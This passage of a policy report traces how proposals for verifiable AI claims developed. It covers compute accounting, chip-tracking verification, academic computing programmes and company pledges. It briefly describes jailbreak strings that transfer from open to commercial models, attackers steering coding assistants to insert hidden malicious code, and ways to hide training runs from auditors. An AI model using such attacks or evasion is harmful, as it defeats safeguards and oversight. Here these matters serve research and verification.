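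The order in which features arrived also supports this explanation. Google launched Private AI Compute before outside experts could inspect its attestation evidence, and Intel's independent checking service became generally available only after customers were already using Google's enclaves. If accountability had been the main aim, companies would presumably have started with what outsiders need to check them. Uses aimed at the public are still mostly pilots and proposals. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts commercial systems like Microsoft's so that a public funding body could show how an AI model had assessed applications.

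The explanation fits Apple less well. Apple promises to publish its server software and pays researchers to look for flaws, though very few iPhone owners will ever examine it. The most likely reason is that Apple sells privacy to people who can't check it themselves, so it needs experts to check it for them. Customers' demand for confidentiality has produced some public accountability. The 2020 report doubted that consumers would press for verification, but they may not have to if a company believes that outside checks will help it sell phones.

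Demand for confidentiality alone cannot explain why enclaves spread, however, because differential privacy and encrypted computation also keep data confidential and are used much less in large AI models. Customers wanted confidentiality, but mainly in forms that kept the model fast and capable. A well-run enclave reduces a chip's output by only a few per cent. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, is about as good as models from five years earlier, and encrypted computation is still far too slow for large models.

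The Gemini pilot depended on both commercial spending and support for nonprofit work. It ran on a type of machine that Google already rented to businesses, whose demand had helped pay for the hardware. A nonprofit developed the software that turned the machine into a tool for outside evaluators. It had spent nearly a decade on the problem, with support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and several technology companies.

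## Measuring computing power

An enclave can prove which program one chip is running, but not what a company's other chips are doing. Training a large model takes so much computation that a developer hiding a project must also hide the computing power it uses. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to compare a company's total computing power with the amount its declared projects used.

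In 2020 even an honest developer would have struggled to report how much computing power a project used, because the field had no standard way to count it. One team might report only its final training run, while another included failed attempts. The 2020 report therefore recommended a detailed account of just one project as a trial. It advised against making such accounts compulsory, since nobody knew what they would cost or who should see them.

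One of its examples of the difficulty was OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it for ten months, changing the code along the way without restarting. Training a new version from scratch with the final code later took two months and about a fifth of the computing power. OpenAI could honestly give either figure for how much computing the program took.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

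Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The simplest estimate starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³ comes from the same formula with a more exact number of parameters, so it isn't an independent check.

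The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it actually achieves. This share is usually well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The two methods use mostly different records, so a false declaration has to pass both checks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discussed checking whether the methods agree as one way for the EU to verify what developers declare. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, appeared in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

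### The auditor's check

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor finds that the company used a cluster of 10,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that utilisation was about 40%. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the cluster performed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That leaves 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, over a third of the total and enough to train a second large model. But the auditor has to rule out several innocent causes before suspecting one:

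- *Low utilisation.* If the chips achieved only 26% of their peak speed, the declared run accounts for everything. The auditor needs measurements here, because a guess can create or remove the whole gap.
- *Failed runs.* When training goes wrong, engineers often return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work. The logs should show this.
- *Experiments.* Developers test ideas on smaller models first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to research and development, and that only a minority of that paid for the final training runs of released models.
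- *Inference*, which means running finished models for customers or staff. Billing and traffic records can support this explanation.

A dishonest company could label a secret training run as "experiments", so the auditor should look at individual jobs, starting with the largest. The check is also much more useful for one cluster over a known period than for a whole company, where the gap between total computing and final training runs would usually be more than a third.

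### What number formats and reused models do to the count

Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, with less precision, in 8 bits. Many AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the peak speed in the hardware formula depends on the number format. Brundage and colleagues had warned that mixing formats would make counts hard to compare.

The results can differ widely for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese developer released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times as high.

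DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. At a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is reasonably close to the compute of the declared run. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. An auditor who applied the same 40% to the higher 8-bit peak would get 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and might suspect a hidden run larger than the declared one. More likely, the chips achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

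DeepSeek also said that its figures left out earlier research and experiments, but many news stories treated its $5.6 million estimate for training as the cost of developing the model.

If a company starts with a free model and trains it a little more, the computing it did itself is a misleadingly low measure of what the resulting model can do. Adding the original developer's computing corrects this but would confuse an auditor trying to find out what the company did with its own chips. A full account needs to keep the two totals separate.

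### The nearest thing to a full account

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind OLMo, published an account that comes close to the 2020 request. They estimated the environmental impact of a series of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, including development work, which had about half as much impact as the final training runs. They also found that power use during training varied between roughly 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum, so auditors have good reason to distrust a single reading.

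If the same ratio held for computing in the hypothetical audit, development would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would explain nearly the whole gap. An auditor without a benchmark like this can't tell whether a gap is suspicious or normal. But one small developer's ratio may be a poor guide to a frontier company, and the researchers were mainly interested in energy, water and carbon emissions.

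The 2020 report called for a detailed account of computing power from only one laboratory, and the Allen Institute largely provided this five years later, though for different reasons. But the institute already publishes its models, data and code, so it has little to hide. No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable account.

### Companies disclose less while laws ask for more

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but withheld GPT-4's in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Other frontier developers have mostly withheld theirs too. Meta was an exception in 2024, when it reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

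The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores developers out of 100. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to the 2025 edition, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the companies and questions covered, but the results do not support the hope that voluntary reporting would gradually improve.

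Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with estimates based on hardware, spending and models' performance. It estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such estimates are accurate enough to track the industry's growth, but even those Epoch calls "confident" may be wrong by a factor of about three, so an outsider can't use them to catch a company that under-reports by a third.

Meanwhile, governments started using training compute to decide which models to regulate. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards.

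| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report to the government on training, security and red team results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
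| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The developer has to report critical safety incidents, and large developers also publish safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's threshold is a presumption, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of parameters or the size of their dataset. The public usually can't check which side of a threshold a model falls on, because the company no longer publishes how much computing power it used.

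### The EU's instructions for counting

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply much of the common standard that was missing in 2020. An annex gives both formulas, and developers may choose either. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. The total should cover all computing that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions.

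| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and red team exercises |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of any existing models whose parameters the developer builds in | Training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns |
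| | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |
| | Training of reward models |

These rules are sensible for estimating how capable a model might be. They are less useful to an auditor looking for hidden work, because a company can follow them and still leave most of its computing out of the total.

Developers are also allowed an error of up to 30% of their estimate, as long as they document their assumptions. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. In the invented audit, the developer could have declared 2 × 10²⁵ in good faith after using 2.6 × 10²⁵, which would halve the unexplained amount.

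Comparing the methods can reveal discrepancies that an auditor would want to investigate, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. The Commission used the hardware method on a language model with 1 billion parameters, assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. The chips were probably much less busy than the Commission assumed, or spent many of the hours on something else.

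### Counting chips to check an agreement

Brundage and colleagues also discussed computing power in an appendix on arms control, which was mainly about military AI. States are more likely to keep an agreement when they can tell whether others are keeping it. This is very hard with software because anyone can easily copy code, data or a trained model. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, and each can do only a finite, known number of operations per second. Brundage and colleagues called this discussion exploratory and offered no design.

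Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. A government or international body would use the scheme to check that nobody had carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip records a fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in an innocent model just before each one.
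2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors take fingerprints from a sample of chips and check that the transcripts would really have produced them.
3. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, checking *s* chips at random would miss all of those used with probability 0.99^*s*, so 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. In Shavit's example, a chip records a fingerprint only about once every ten days, so a few will have recorded nothing in a month, which raises the number of checks to 242.

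Smaller training runs take more checks to catch because they use fewer chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that catching a run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300 checks a year, compared with 771 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching runs of that larger size worldwide would take about 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

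The scheme depends on solving problems that Shavit left open. Inspectors can't repeat a whole training run to check a transcript, and developers won't want to show them the data. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, that is hard to tell apart from training. Shavit assumed that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their security features, so the plan relies on physical inspections to find signs of tampering.

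### After "Pacing the Frontier"

For three years, measuring computing power was mostly a research topic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify compliance, but neither government had asked for such a plan.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" brought the subject much more attention in July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These employees were asking for a way to solve the "race to the bottom"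 problem from the 2020 report.

In August IFP, a think tank in Washington, wrote that even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world worked on the technical side of AI verification. It described several approaches, none of them mature. Meters on a data centre's power supply could indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. A rival could rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matched what had been declared. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the other side had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

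IFP proposed a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to build prototypes. It also proposed a contest with prizes for teams that cheated on mock agreements without being caught and for teams that caught cheaters. The contest is probably the better test, because a meter's success at a cooperative company is little evidence that it would work at a dishonest one.

Some researchers are trying to avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This provides raw evidence of what the computers did, but only in declared data centres.

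Hidden data centres may be the harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided verification into keeping control of declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding those already hidden. They concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first, as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but located only 15% in particular facilities. It had looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would locate more chips.

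Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The hypothetical audit involved the same number of chips, running at about the same speed. A data centre at the limit of reliable detection could therefore exceed the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in less than ten months.

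New chips are easier to track. About 90% of the most advanced ones come from one company, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Nuclear material also comes from a concentrated supply chain, but border guards can detect its radiation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal.

Diplomacy has moved somewhat faster than verification technology. By November 2026 the United States and China were setting up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explored what the two countries might verify and concluded that practical arrangements would need more research and testing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*,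 David (in Somerville) (2026) thought that a treaty to pause training, if signed now, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but IFP similarly concluded that "pacing" could simply mean pausing without better tools.

### Does training compute still measure what matters?

All these schemes depend on dangerous models needing a lot of computing to train, but developers keep finding ways to train models with less. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the EU's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the invented audit could do that much computing in under two weeks.

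Developers also increasingly improve results by using more computing power after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Training thresholds don't include this computing power. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. A small model can also learn from a large one, and the EU doesn't require the small model's developer to count the compute used to train the large one.

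This is a serious objection to using a fixed number of FLOP as a measure of danger. It is a weaker objection to a threshold that only decides which models to examine more closely, particularly if regulators can add models that fall below it. Shavit also argued that the most worrying training runs may be those at the frontier, which will probably remain large enough to catch with few inspections. That helps with the first model to reach a dangerous ability, but much less with cheaper models that later match it.

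When a model reasons for longer, it uses more computing, which still appears in a company's hardware total. But the more computing a company uses to run its models, the easier it is to hide a training run among ordinary use, and the more an auditor needs logs of individual jobs to find out what the chips were used for.

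## Computing power for academic researchers

Academics are well placed to check an AI developer's claims because they usually have no stake in its profits, but testing a large model can take more computing power than their universities have. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked governments to spend substantially more on computing for academic research. Governments have other reasons to do this, such as training workers and keeping up with foreign competitors, but the 2020 request was specifically meant to help researchers without a financial interest verify industry's claims. A country could benefit greatly from buying thousands of chips for drug discovery without making that verification any easier.

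The 2020 report described four ways in which academics could use the extra computing:

- *Open alternatives.* They could build open versions of commercial systems for anyone to examine.
- *Local testing.* With their own copy of a model, they could run tests that a company's chat window doesn't allow.
- *Automated testing.* They could use AI systems to search other AI systems for hidden biases and failures.
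- *Replication.* They could repeat a training run to see whether it really took as much computing as the developer said.

Companies were already giving universities computing credits in 2020, but Brundage and colleagues didn't consider this a reliable long-term solution, because the size of such programmes depends on how well the company is doing. They were less sure how much computing power researchers would need to check companies' claims. Running a trained model takes far less than training one, but a tester may have to run it many times.

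### Four chips each

Later that year, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the problem the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had increased their presence since deep learning took off in 2012, while less prestigious universities had lost ground. They attributed this decline to a lack of computing power.

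Tamay Besiroglu, one of the 2020 report's authors, later led *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), a study of about 650 notable AI models. Of the quarter of models that used the most computing for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. The researchers excluded models that were notable only because many people used them, since including them would have favoured companies with large customer bases.

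The divide also affects how much outsiders can check. From a sample of 94 conference papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an all-academic team had an 81% chance of publishing its code, compared with about 49% for an all-industry team. The sample is small, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is consistent with companies' incentives, since publishing code may help their competitors.

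*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of academics' computing power. It surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. The survey recruited respondents through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found a median of four GPUs in published papers. The mean was 46, because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

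Academics can do more with four GPUs than many of them assume. Pythia-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four GPUs with well-chosen settings could repeat the training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. This is close to the fourth use in the 2020 report, because it shows that the model could have been trained with much less computing. They also estimated that a model seven times as large would take the same four GPUs 170 days. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated, which they could do only because Pythia's developers had published their settings.

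Academic researchers may be unable even to run the largest open models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a researcher would need at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need them.

More computing power doesn't guarantee influential research, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that groups with more computing power had some advantage, but that groups with little also produced highly cited papers. Citations are a poor measure of scrutiny, though, because a careful test that confirms a company's claim may attract very few and still be the kind of work the 2020 report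 was meant to encourage.

### What governments built

The US scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), grew out of a campaign that was already under way when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they cited an earlier proposal by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered a task force to study the idea. The task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this would buy computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. The plan listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that would benefit.

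The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, started a pilot in January 2024 using public supercomputers and contributions from companies. Congress had still not fully authorised or funded the scheme by June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had nevertheless reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years.

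In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. That is $7 million a year, compared with the $55–65 million the NAIRR Task Force had estimated the scheme would need to run. The award also can't be spent on machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has a separate $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The US has therefore partly adopted the 2020 recommendation, with far less new money than its task force wanted.

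Other governments have spent more directly on machines, or plan to.

| Scheme | Money | Machines | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Research Resource | £300 million, announced in 2023 | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel chips | Isambard-AI fully opened in July 2025; the government plans 20 times as much capacity by 2030 |
| EU AI factories and gigafactories | €20 billion for gigafactories, as first announced in 2025 | Factories use public supercomputers; each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips | The EU had chosen 19 factories by October 2025; gigafactories are still planned |
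| New York's Empire AI | $400 million at its launch in 2024, from the state and private donors | A shared centre at the University at Buffalo | In use by member universities |
| California's CalCompute | Depends on a later state budget | None specified | SB 53 requires a plan by 1 January 2027 |

These schemes are small compared with a single developer's plans. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips under a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. That is up to about 180 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, although the chips aren't directly comparable. Even at $20 billion, the deal would cost nearly eight times as much as the whole six-year plan for the NAIRR.

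Governments will also struggle to keep up with the frontier after buying computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued, it would grow about 28-fold in the two years between the purchases that the NAIRR task force proposed. Public money can pay for a lot of testing by academics, though it can't realistically give them their own frontier models.

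Through the NAIRR, Nvidia offers researchers at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). A DGX machine normally has eight chips, so four machines have 32, eight times the academic norm. Running at the speed and utilisation assumed in the invented audit, these chips would perform about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in 30 days, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This would be ample for most tests of a finished model. However, the arrangement leaves academics relying on a company that sells chips to the developers they might want to criticise, the kind of dependence Brundage and colleagues hoped public funding would avoid.

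Public computing is unevenly distributed too. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national machines and about three-quarters of the computing time. This is a problem for fairness but less clearly for verification, since a few well-equipped groups can check a claim on everyone's behalf.

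### What researchers did with the machines

The NAIRR pilot began with a purpose close to the one in the 2020 report. MeriTalk reported that the pilot's first call invited projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The 35 winners, announced in May 2024, included studies of the safety and security of language models. But the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* also lists projects that use AI but don't check developers' claims, such as mapping permafrost, modelling aquatic ecosystems and identifying farm pests.

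The share of public computing that goes to scrutinizing commercial AI models is hard to calculate. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, noted that records for NSF's shared machines showed an increase in computing for computer science, but that further analysis was needed to determine whether the increase went to AI research. Projects that test commercial models would be even harder to identify.

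NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, and the choice gives some idea of the agency's priorities. Three cover crop pests, cancer treatment, and how well AI models can untie knots in a simulated world. The other two are closer to what the 2020 report proposed. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could get AI coding assistants to insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal, and found a new kind of security risk. The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which helps researchers study the internals of large language models.

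The rest of NSF's update is largely about economic growth and staying ahead in a "global AI race". This doesn't prevent anyone from using the NAIRR to test a company's claims, and Bruch lists interpretability, security and trust among its goals. But when a programme is justified by national competitiveness, its managers have little reason to favour a project that might embarrass a leading American company. Britain linked public computing power to AI testing more explicitly in 2023, when it promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, although this helped official testing more than it helped academics.

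The National Deep Inference Fabric is probably the best design so far for the 2020 report's purpose. It keeps large open models running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program specifying which of a model's internal values to read or change, sends it to the Fabric and gets the results back. Many people can share one copy of a model, so somebody with a laptop can run an experiment on a system that wouldn't fit on a typical university's four chips. However, the Fabric can only host models whose parameters it has, and the leading American developers don't release the parameters of their best models.

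Researchers have also used public supercomputers to train open alternatives to commercial models. In 2022 BigScience, an international group of volunteers, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. The training used 384 chips for about three and a half months. The Allen Institute for AI trained part of its first OLMo series on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that universities in Switzerland would share 10,000 advanced chips. Swiss public institutions released a model called Apertus in 2025, along with its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier.

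Researchers can use open models to find flaws in closed ones. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions found strings of text that made open models answer dangerous requests, then tried the same strings on commercial systems whose internals they couldn't see. The strings often worked on OpenAI's models, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 they succeeded only about 2% of the time. A flaw found in an open model may therefore exist in a commercial one, but researchers have to test the commercial model to find out.

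### When the weights are closed

The most serious objection to the 2020 recommendation is that more computing power doesn't give academics access to companies' models. They still can't look inside Claude or GPT, or retrain either model to see what it can do without its safeguards. They also can't replicate the training, because the companies publish too little about their data and methods. Brundage and colleagues wrote when, as they put it, AI research was still largely open, and they expected computing power to be a limiting factor for anyone building an alternative. Developers have since become much more secretive.

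The research that followed Google's 2018 release of the parameters of BERT, a language model, supports this objection. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Researchers could start examining BERT closely without a national computing programme because they could get a copy and it was small enough to run on the machines they had.

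Today's best open-weight models are much larger, so the shortage of chips still matters for them. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. An academic with enough computing power can test a Chinese developer's claims about its model quite thoroughly, but an American developer's claims about a closed model are much harder to check. This is an odd result, because American and European governments fund academic computing programmes partly to compete with China.

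Academics can also get access to AI companies' models through research access programmes. When the NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic contributed access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, which may have been useful but did not help anyone check Claude. Such credits usually give researchers only black-box access, which limits them in the same ways it limits auditors.

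These programmes are also better at giving out access than at making sure people can use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten academic access programmes in September 2026, six of them run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long the access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it or what came of it. Most left unclear whether a researcher could start work without further university approval. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace and asked a university's IT department whether students could use it for research with public data. Eighteen days later, the only reply was an automated ticket. One slow department proves little about universities in general, but a company could count those 25 seats as a contribution to science even if nobody had used them.

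On balance, academics trying to check claims about the most capable models are now held back more by closed weights than by a lack of chips, while the lack of chips is the larger obstacle for open models. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that the NAIRR could set a common protocol for giving academics controlled access to commercial models. If it also decided who got access, developers could no longer choose which academics study their models. The NAIRR already reviews applications for computing time, so it has some of the necessary procedures, but developers would have to agree to let it decide or be required to by law.

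## How the proposals reached company pledges

Most of the 2020 report's mechanisms depend on either a developer's consent or a law, as academic access to closed models does. In the United States, developers have often given that consent through voluntary pledges. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, several of which resemble what Brundage and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. The report's ideas could have reached the pledges in several ways, but there is little evidence for most of them.

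### OpenAI's plan to adopt "several"

When the 2020 report came out, OpenAI announced that it would research the mechanisms further with its co-authors and would look to adopt several of them "in the future". This pledge barely counts as a verifiable claim. It gave no date and named no mechanism, so no observation could have shown that OpenAI had broken its word.

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had done enough to say that it had kept its pledge. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April the company launched a bug bounty, though it covered ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. In May its researchers published a method for using GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in an older model, which counts as support for interpretability research. But the company also became more secretive about computing power.

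None of this shows that the report changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI employees helped write the report, so it may partly have described work the company already wanted to do. An internal plan citing the 2020 recommendations as the reason for testing GPT-4 would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Seven mechanisms in *Science*

In December 2021, twelve of the 59 authors, including all five lead authors, published a short update in the journal *Science*. Avin and colleagues kept the four institutional and three software mechanisms but dropped all three hardware ones. They didn't explain why, but they wrote that their mechanisms focused on systems at or close to deployment. That may be part of the reason, since measuring computing power is mostly useful for checking what a company does during training. The cut was unlucky in hindsight, because secure hardware spread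 faster than most of the mechanisms they kept, and governments now use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

The *Science* article was also firmer about consequences. Avin and colleagues wrote that audits can contribute to trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences, and they raised the possibility of legally requiring incident sharing. They pointed out that the EU's proposed AI law, published that April, already included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. The 2020 report came out early enough to have influenced the proposal, but the Commission had an obvious model in European product safety law, which had used technical records and outside assessors for decades.

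An article in *Science* probably brought the ideas to people who would not have read the full report. It is only a loose fit as a route to the 2023 pledges, though. Both left out the hardware mechanisms, but the pledges also left out audits and audit trails, which the article had kept.

### Authors in new jobs

Several authors later held posts where they could have promoted the mechanisms. Jack Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which Amanda Askell also joined. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. Beth Barnes founded METR. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Jasmine Wang later led a team. Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, the auditing institute, and lists Gillian Hadfield, another 2020 author, among its advisers.

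OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House pledges in July 2023, when Brundage worked at OpenAI, Clark worked at Anthropic, and Toner was on OpenAI's board. Their positions gave them an opportunity to promote the 2020 recommendations but don't show that they did. AI policy was a small field in 2020, and the 59 specialists who wrote the report probably included some people whom new institutions would want to hire. Their expertise could explain both their work on the report and their jobs. Brundage has linked AVERI to the report, but AVERI dates from 2025, so this has no bearing on what companies promised in 2023.

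### Eight promises to the White House

The companies' pledges, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), don't mention the 2020 report. Comparing the two shows which of the report's requests the companies accepted.

| 2020 mechanism | Nearest promise in July 2023 | Difference from the 2020 request |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | None, though outside experts help with red teaming | Missing |
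| Red team exercises | Internal and external exercises for major releases | Stronger: lists dangers to test for and requires companies to disclose their procedures |
| Bias and safety bounties | Bounties, contests or prizes, or adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty | Asks for more than a pilot, but doesn't mention bias |
| Sharing of AI incidents | "Work toward" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Covers more subjects, but doesn't ask companies to report incidents or tell the public |
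| Audit trail | None | Missing |
| Interpretability | Advance research on it | Similar, but without the focus on auditing |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | "Advancing privacy" | Much vaguer |
| Secure hardware | Keep unreleased model weights (a model's parameters) in an "appropriately secure environment" | Protects the company's property but gives outsiders no new evidence |
| Measurement of computing power | None | Missing |
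| Computing power for academia | None | Missing, though the 2020 request was to governments |

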